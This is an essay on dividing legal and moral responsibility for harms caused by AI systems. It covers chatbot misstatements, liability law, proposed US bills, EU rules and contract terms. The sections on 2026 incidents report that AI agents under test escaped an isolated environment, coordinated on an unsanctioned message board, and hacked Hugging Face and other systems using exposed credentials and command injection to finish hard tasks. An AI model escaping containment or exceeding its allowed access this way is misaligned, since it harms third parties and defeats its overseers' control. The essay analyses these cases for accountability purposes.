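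Emma Wiles, one of the researchers, compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and then coming to believe that Steve made the mistake. The misplaced blame can contribute to the harm, because a manager who thinks ALEX-3 will be held responsible for the document reads it less carefully. But the finding comes from one subgroup, and companies that put AI agents on their organizational charts may differ from others in ways that also affect how their managers check work.

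Many businesses have not settled who should answer for such errors. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. About a quarter held the employee using the AI responsible for a serious mistake, another quarter blamed that employee's manager, and a similar share blamed the company's risk team. About 10% chose the vendor, and about 10% were unsure. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* reports that when Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the study, asks senior leaders about this, they most often say they have never thought about it.

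An incident that Entrepreneur describes shows why a single answer to who is to blame would often be wrong. An employee of a large American retailer used AI to automate emails to customers but made a mistake in the instructions. In under six hours, the AI sent false messages about refunds and cancellations to more than 18,000 people. The employee was careless, perhaps only slightly. If the retailer also let one person's instructions reach that many customers without a trial run or a limit on the number of emails, his manager and the risk team were probably careless too. The vendor's share of the blame would depend on facts that Entrepreneur doesn't give, such as whether its product offered a limit that the retailer had switched off.

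In the Wharton study, 48% of managers said they let AI do work but required a person to approve it before it took effect. That person will be the obvious one to blame when something goes wrong, even if she didn't have time to read what she approved.

Heads of computing departments already expect to be in that position. A survey that UAI's *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) describes questioned 1,001 senior IT executives in the United States in May 2026. Three in four thought that their department's leaders would take the blame if an AI agent broke company rules, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice as many as would blame the vendor. Yet six in ten said that IT had never formally approved most of the AI agents in use at their organisations. (Workato, which sells software for controlling such agents, commissioned the survey and had an interest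 in the result.)

These executives would be a crumple zone if other departments installed the agents without telling them. But nearly two-thirds also expected a serious public incident at their own company within 18 months. An executive who expects one and doesn't tell the board can't later excuse herself by saying the agents belonged to other departments. If she asks for the authority to switch off unapproved agents and the board refuses, most of the blame for what the agents do next belongs to the board and the departments that installed them.

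## Dividing responsibility for a deployed AI system

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. He flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, but when he submitted his claim, he learned that the airline did not give the reduction after a trip, a rule stated on another page of its website. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, told customers.

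In its 2024 ruling, quoted in Sookman (2024), the tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The airline's argument should have failed even if Moffatt had spoken to an employee, since employers are normally responsible for what their employees tell customers.

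Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which, as Mondaq explains, requires a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. The tribunal found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be at fault. Because Air Canada offered no evidence about who had designed the chatbot, the case does not show how to divide the cost between an airline and its supplier.

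California has since barred a bolder version of the argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that a plaintiff complains of. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, they cannot argue in their defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted", which is more accurate. The plaintiff must still prove who is responsible, and a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another company was more at fault.

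### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share code. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, quotes OpenAI's explanation that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", in this case hacking as a shortcut to solving a difficult problem.

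On 21 July, OpenAI reported its agents' part in the attack. It also paused some of its training and later published a technical report. Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, and in September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) then sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its founder said it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and was still fighting it in November.

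In the other incident, in June, AI agents targeted the Australian government's portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Dickinson Wright lists it with the Hugging Face attack and a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers later linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. OpenAI has also said that it notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' actions, such as using exposed credentials and injecting commands into databases.

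If the agents in Australia saw only published totals, no patient lost anything. The agency would still have had to find out what the agents had accessed, even though it had neither asked for them nor signed a contract with whoever ran them.

### What each party controlled, foresaw and gained

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI filled almost every role. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's complaint that OpenAI "is both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm", and OpenAI's own staff were running the tests. More often, several parties share these roles, as with the letting program that evicted a tenant whose boiler had broken. The table covers a case in which an AI company built the program, a property company uses it, and a clerk there oversees it. A user here is someone who deals with the program from outside, such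 as a tenant or an airline passenger.

| | Controlled | Could foresee | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in limits, tests before release | The kinds of failure that tests and past incidents reveal | Fees from every customer |
| Deployer | Which tasks the program does, with what powers and checks | That it would sometimes evict the wrong people | Lower wage costs |
| Operator | Single decisions, if she has the time and authority to stop them | Errors that show on her screen | Her wage |
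| User | What she told the program | Very little | Perhaps a quicker reply |
| Owner | Who runs the companies, and how much profit they must return | What directors and the press disclosed | Dividends and a higher share price |

Blame should depend on the first two columns, because it requires that someone could have known better and acted on that knowledge. The property company is most likely to be at fault, since it let the program send notices that nobody had read. The developer is also at fault if it said nothing after its tests showed that the program ignored disputes about repairs. A clerk with seven seconds for each decision is hardly at fault. Among the owners, a majority shareholder who insisted on fewer checks to save money is much more open to blame than a teacher whose pension fund holds a few shares.

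The cost of harm can instead fall on whoever gained from the system, or on whoever could have prevented the harm cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should, as a rule, fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. LASST makes a related argument in its complaint. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and other technology leaders had urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority, and that LASST says it is unfair for OpenAI to push the costs of its own unsafe decisions onto others. If 10,000 companies each spent $5,000 on guarding against escaped AI agents, the total would be $50 million. If an AI company could contain its agents for $10 million, leaving the job to everyone else would be wasteful as well as unfair. But organisations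 have to defend themselves against human hackers anyway, so the comparison should include only the extra cost of guarding against AI agents.

Owners pay mainly through lower profits, and limited liability normally protects them from the company's debts. If a company has paid its owners $5 million in dividends, has $2 million left and then owes victims $8 million, the victims may share $2 million while the owners keep most or all of the dividends. The owners' gain is a reason to require the company to carry insurance before it takes the risk.

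Whoever has the records owes the explanation, and usually more than one party has them. The property company can say which notices went out and why nobody read them, but probably only the developer can investigate why the model weighed the arrears as it did. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that AI agents now work too fast and do too much for people to supervise in detail, and asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents. If he is right about supervision, records matter more, because nobody will have watched the harm happen.

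The property company and the developer also share the job of repair. The company can find the tenant somewhere to live and take away the program's power to evict, but only the developer can retrain the model for everyone else who uses it.

The case for blaming OpenAI over Hugging Face rests on the company's own choices, not on its agents' plans. Lotz reports that LASST alleges OpenAI disabled the agents' cyber guardrails and set them tasks that they could not solve as intended. Neither choice is plainly wrong, since a company may have to remove a model's usual restraints to find out how dangerous it could be. But removing them gives the company more reason than usual to keep the agents contained, and these agents got out.

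OpenAI might reply that it could not have expected this. That reply is weaker if its agents also caused the earlier incidents, because OpenAI could then have seen the risk in its own records from May and June. The case would resemble that of the chemical works, where the company had every fact it needed but had asked nobody to put them together.

### Four legal routes

Of the legal grounds for compensation, negligence is the closest to moral fault. A claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused her loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a calculation: someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The letting program described earlier led to 20 wrongful evictions a year, five of them because the company had skipped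 a test. If each eviction costs a tenant 10,000, the test would have prevented harm of 50,000. Skipping the test was negligent if running it would have cost 30,000, but not if it would have cost 80,000. No reasonable test would have prevented the other 15 evictions, so those tenants cannot recover damages for negligence.

Under product liability law in most American states, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a manufacturing defect, however careful it was. When the complaint is about the design, many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which brings back much of the negligence test. Software is harder to fit under this law because a court must first accept that it is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, to proceed. Product liability mainly covers injury and property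 damage, so it probably would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money.

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. In an English case of 1834, a servant driving his master's cart had knocked down a pedestrian. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". Dickinson Wright points out that, under the American Law Institute's restatement of the law of agency, a program is an instrument of whoever uses it and not an agent in the legal sense. A company whose AI agent hacks another company to finish its task therefore can't plead that the program was on a frolic. The company remains liable for the employee who started the program, usually even if nobody had approved its use.

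Criminal liability is the hardest to establish, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and the employees who started OpenAI's tests may not have known until later that the agents were inside Hugging Face. In its civil suit, under a Californian law that also requires knowledge, LASST alleges that OpenAI's people caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting something and taking care not to find out. It would cover a manager who was told that agents were escaping and asked to hear no more about it, but not one who never considered that they might escape.

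Treating the company as a group agent helps only a little. In 1987 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and accepted that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. This reasoning lets a court convict a company whose clerks each knew part of the truth, but it doesn't cover facts that none of them knew.

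### What lawmakers have proposed

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill aimed at this difficulty, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused hacking damage. (The bill's "operator" is whoever runs the agent, so it can include a deployer.)

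Under the developer's part of the bill, liability depends on what the company should have guarded against rather than on what it intended, which suits cases like Hugging Face. The operator's part, as MeriTalk summarises it, is odder, because recklessness normally means being aware of a risk and taking it anyway, and it is doubtful whether an AI agent can be reckless in that sense. Hawley put the point better in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he attributed the recklessness to a person or company by proposing to hold users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

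Hawley also sponsors the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, with the Democrat Dick Durbin. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, it would let people harmed by an AI system bring federal product liability claims. It has separate sections for developers and deployers. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

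None of these bills is law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), dated 18 November, describes the Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act as proposals. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if these don't pass by early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Democrats should have a new opportunity once they control Congress, but President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

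The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and the maker of a product can be liable for a defect without being at fault. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, the court can presume either one once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company then has to disprove it.

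But the directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. Neither Hugging Face, which is a company, nor Moffatt, who lost only money, could have claimed under it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people with other losses. If a company had breached a duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A tenant in Europe who loses her home because of a faulty letting program therefore depends mostly on her own country's law.

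### Contracts that make the customer "solely responsible"

While lawmakers consider making AI companies pay, suppliers are using their contracts to pass the cost on to customers. Dickinson Wright quotes the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest builders of AI agents, under which a business customer is "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

Such a term normally binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a court orders the property company to pay the evicted tenant 10,000, and the developer was 70% at fault. The company might recover 7,000 from the developer without the term, but may have to bear the whole 10,000 with it. The tenant never signed the contract, so she can still sue the developer if the law gives her a claim. The term also can't change who was at fault.

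These terms have some justification. The developer of a general-purpose model can't inspect every business that uses it, and the property company decided to let the model evict people. A customer who has read that it alone is responsible also can't easily say later that it trusted the machine. But a term that makes the customer liable for every mistake shifts responsibility away from the party that can retrain the model. A large bank might negotiate a better deal, whereas a landlord with six flats can only accept the terms or buy elsewhere, perhaps under the same conditions. The supplier collects the fees without bearing the risk, much like the software companies Nissenbaum criticised in 1996.

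Legislators can limit contract terms that shift liability. The EU directive bars a company from excluding its liability to an injured person by contract, though businesses can mostly still agree which of them ultimately bears the cost. The AI LEAD Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". In contract law, an unconscionable term is one so unfair that a court will not enforce it. A sensible compromise would let the developer make customers pay for misuse it had warned them about, but not for defects that only the developer could have found.

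### Penalties for persons, firms or the whole market

People who blame greedy owners will want penalties for individuals. Murphy says his bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". The Florida Attorney General (2026) has sued Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI, in a separate case filed on 1 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. A fine on a company may not affect its chief executive, so a personal penalty can influence motives that a corporate one does not. But a chief executive deserves a personal penalty only if a decent person in the same job would have acted differently. One who overruled engineers who wanted better isolation would deserve it, but one whose staff assured him, after proper checks, that the agents could not get out might not.

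Liability for firms fits the account of companies as group agents and suits cases like the chemical works, where no single employee knew enough to be guilty. But the threat of liability is a weak deterrent when the possible harm is greater than the firm could pay for. A developer worth $1 billion that runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage imposes an expected cost of $1 billion on others. It can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and a firm that cared only about money would spend no more than that on prevention.

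That is one reason to have rules for the whole market before any harm occurs, as the system account recommends. Another is that careful firms do not lose business to careless ones if all must meet the same standard. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require AI developers to report incidents, accept independent audits and keep assessing safety. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presented an imminent risk of catastrophe.

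By contrast, the accord that the heads of six leading technology companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary. Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed it because companies could stop being "morally bound". The mill owners of Blackburn had the same problem with their agreement to shorten hours.

The three remedies overlap. A liability law for all AI companies is also a rule for the market, because it makes carelessness more expensive for every competitor at once. Hawley makes an argument about incentives when he predicts that companies would give training more attention if they had to answer for the results. He also opposes letting AI companies collaborate under an exemption from competition law. Someone who accepts the system account can oppose the exemption too, provided that Congress passes the common rules the companies could not safely make for themselves.

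### Whether strict liability punishes the blameless

Critics object that strict liability, which does not depend on fault, is unjust because a developer that took all reasonable care would still have to pay. In the letting program's case, the company would pay 50,000 under negligence for the five evictions it could have avoided, but 200,000 under strict liability for all 20, including the 15 for which it was not at fault.

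The usual reply is that making the company pay does not punish it. Someone also has to bear the remaining 150,000. If the company doesn't, it falls on 15 tenants who are just as blameless and gained nothing from the program. The company chose to use the program, profits from it, and can insure against the program's mistakes or cover them through its prices. The reply is good as long as the law treats the payment as a cost of doing business and not as a verdict on the company. It is less satisfying when one claim forces a small developer to close, which is another argument for compulsory insurance.

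A better objection is that strict liability for machines alone may favour the more harmful method. The letting officers the program replaced had wrongly evicted 40 tenants a year, 30 of them through carelessness. If only 10 of those 30 tenants could prove carelessness, the officers would cost the company 100,000 a year in compensation, and the program would cost it 200,000. The company might then keep the officers, although they would wrongly evict twice as many tenants. The remedy is to apply the same rule to both. If the company had to compensate everyone it wrongly evicted, the officers would cost it 400,000 a year, twice as much as the program.

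The critics have a stronger case when the penalty is criminal. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain, because there were rats in one of its food warehouses, although he had delegated the cleaning to others. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so, not that he meant any harm or knew the rats were still there. The Court also recognised a defence for executives who were powerless to prevent or correct a violation. Park was fined $250. A prison sentence on the same basis would be much harder to defend, because a conviction publicly marks someone as deserving censure, and insurance can't undo that. A prosecutor who wants to imprison an AI executive should have to show what the executive knew, what she could have done, and that she chose not to do it.
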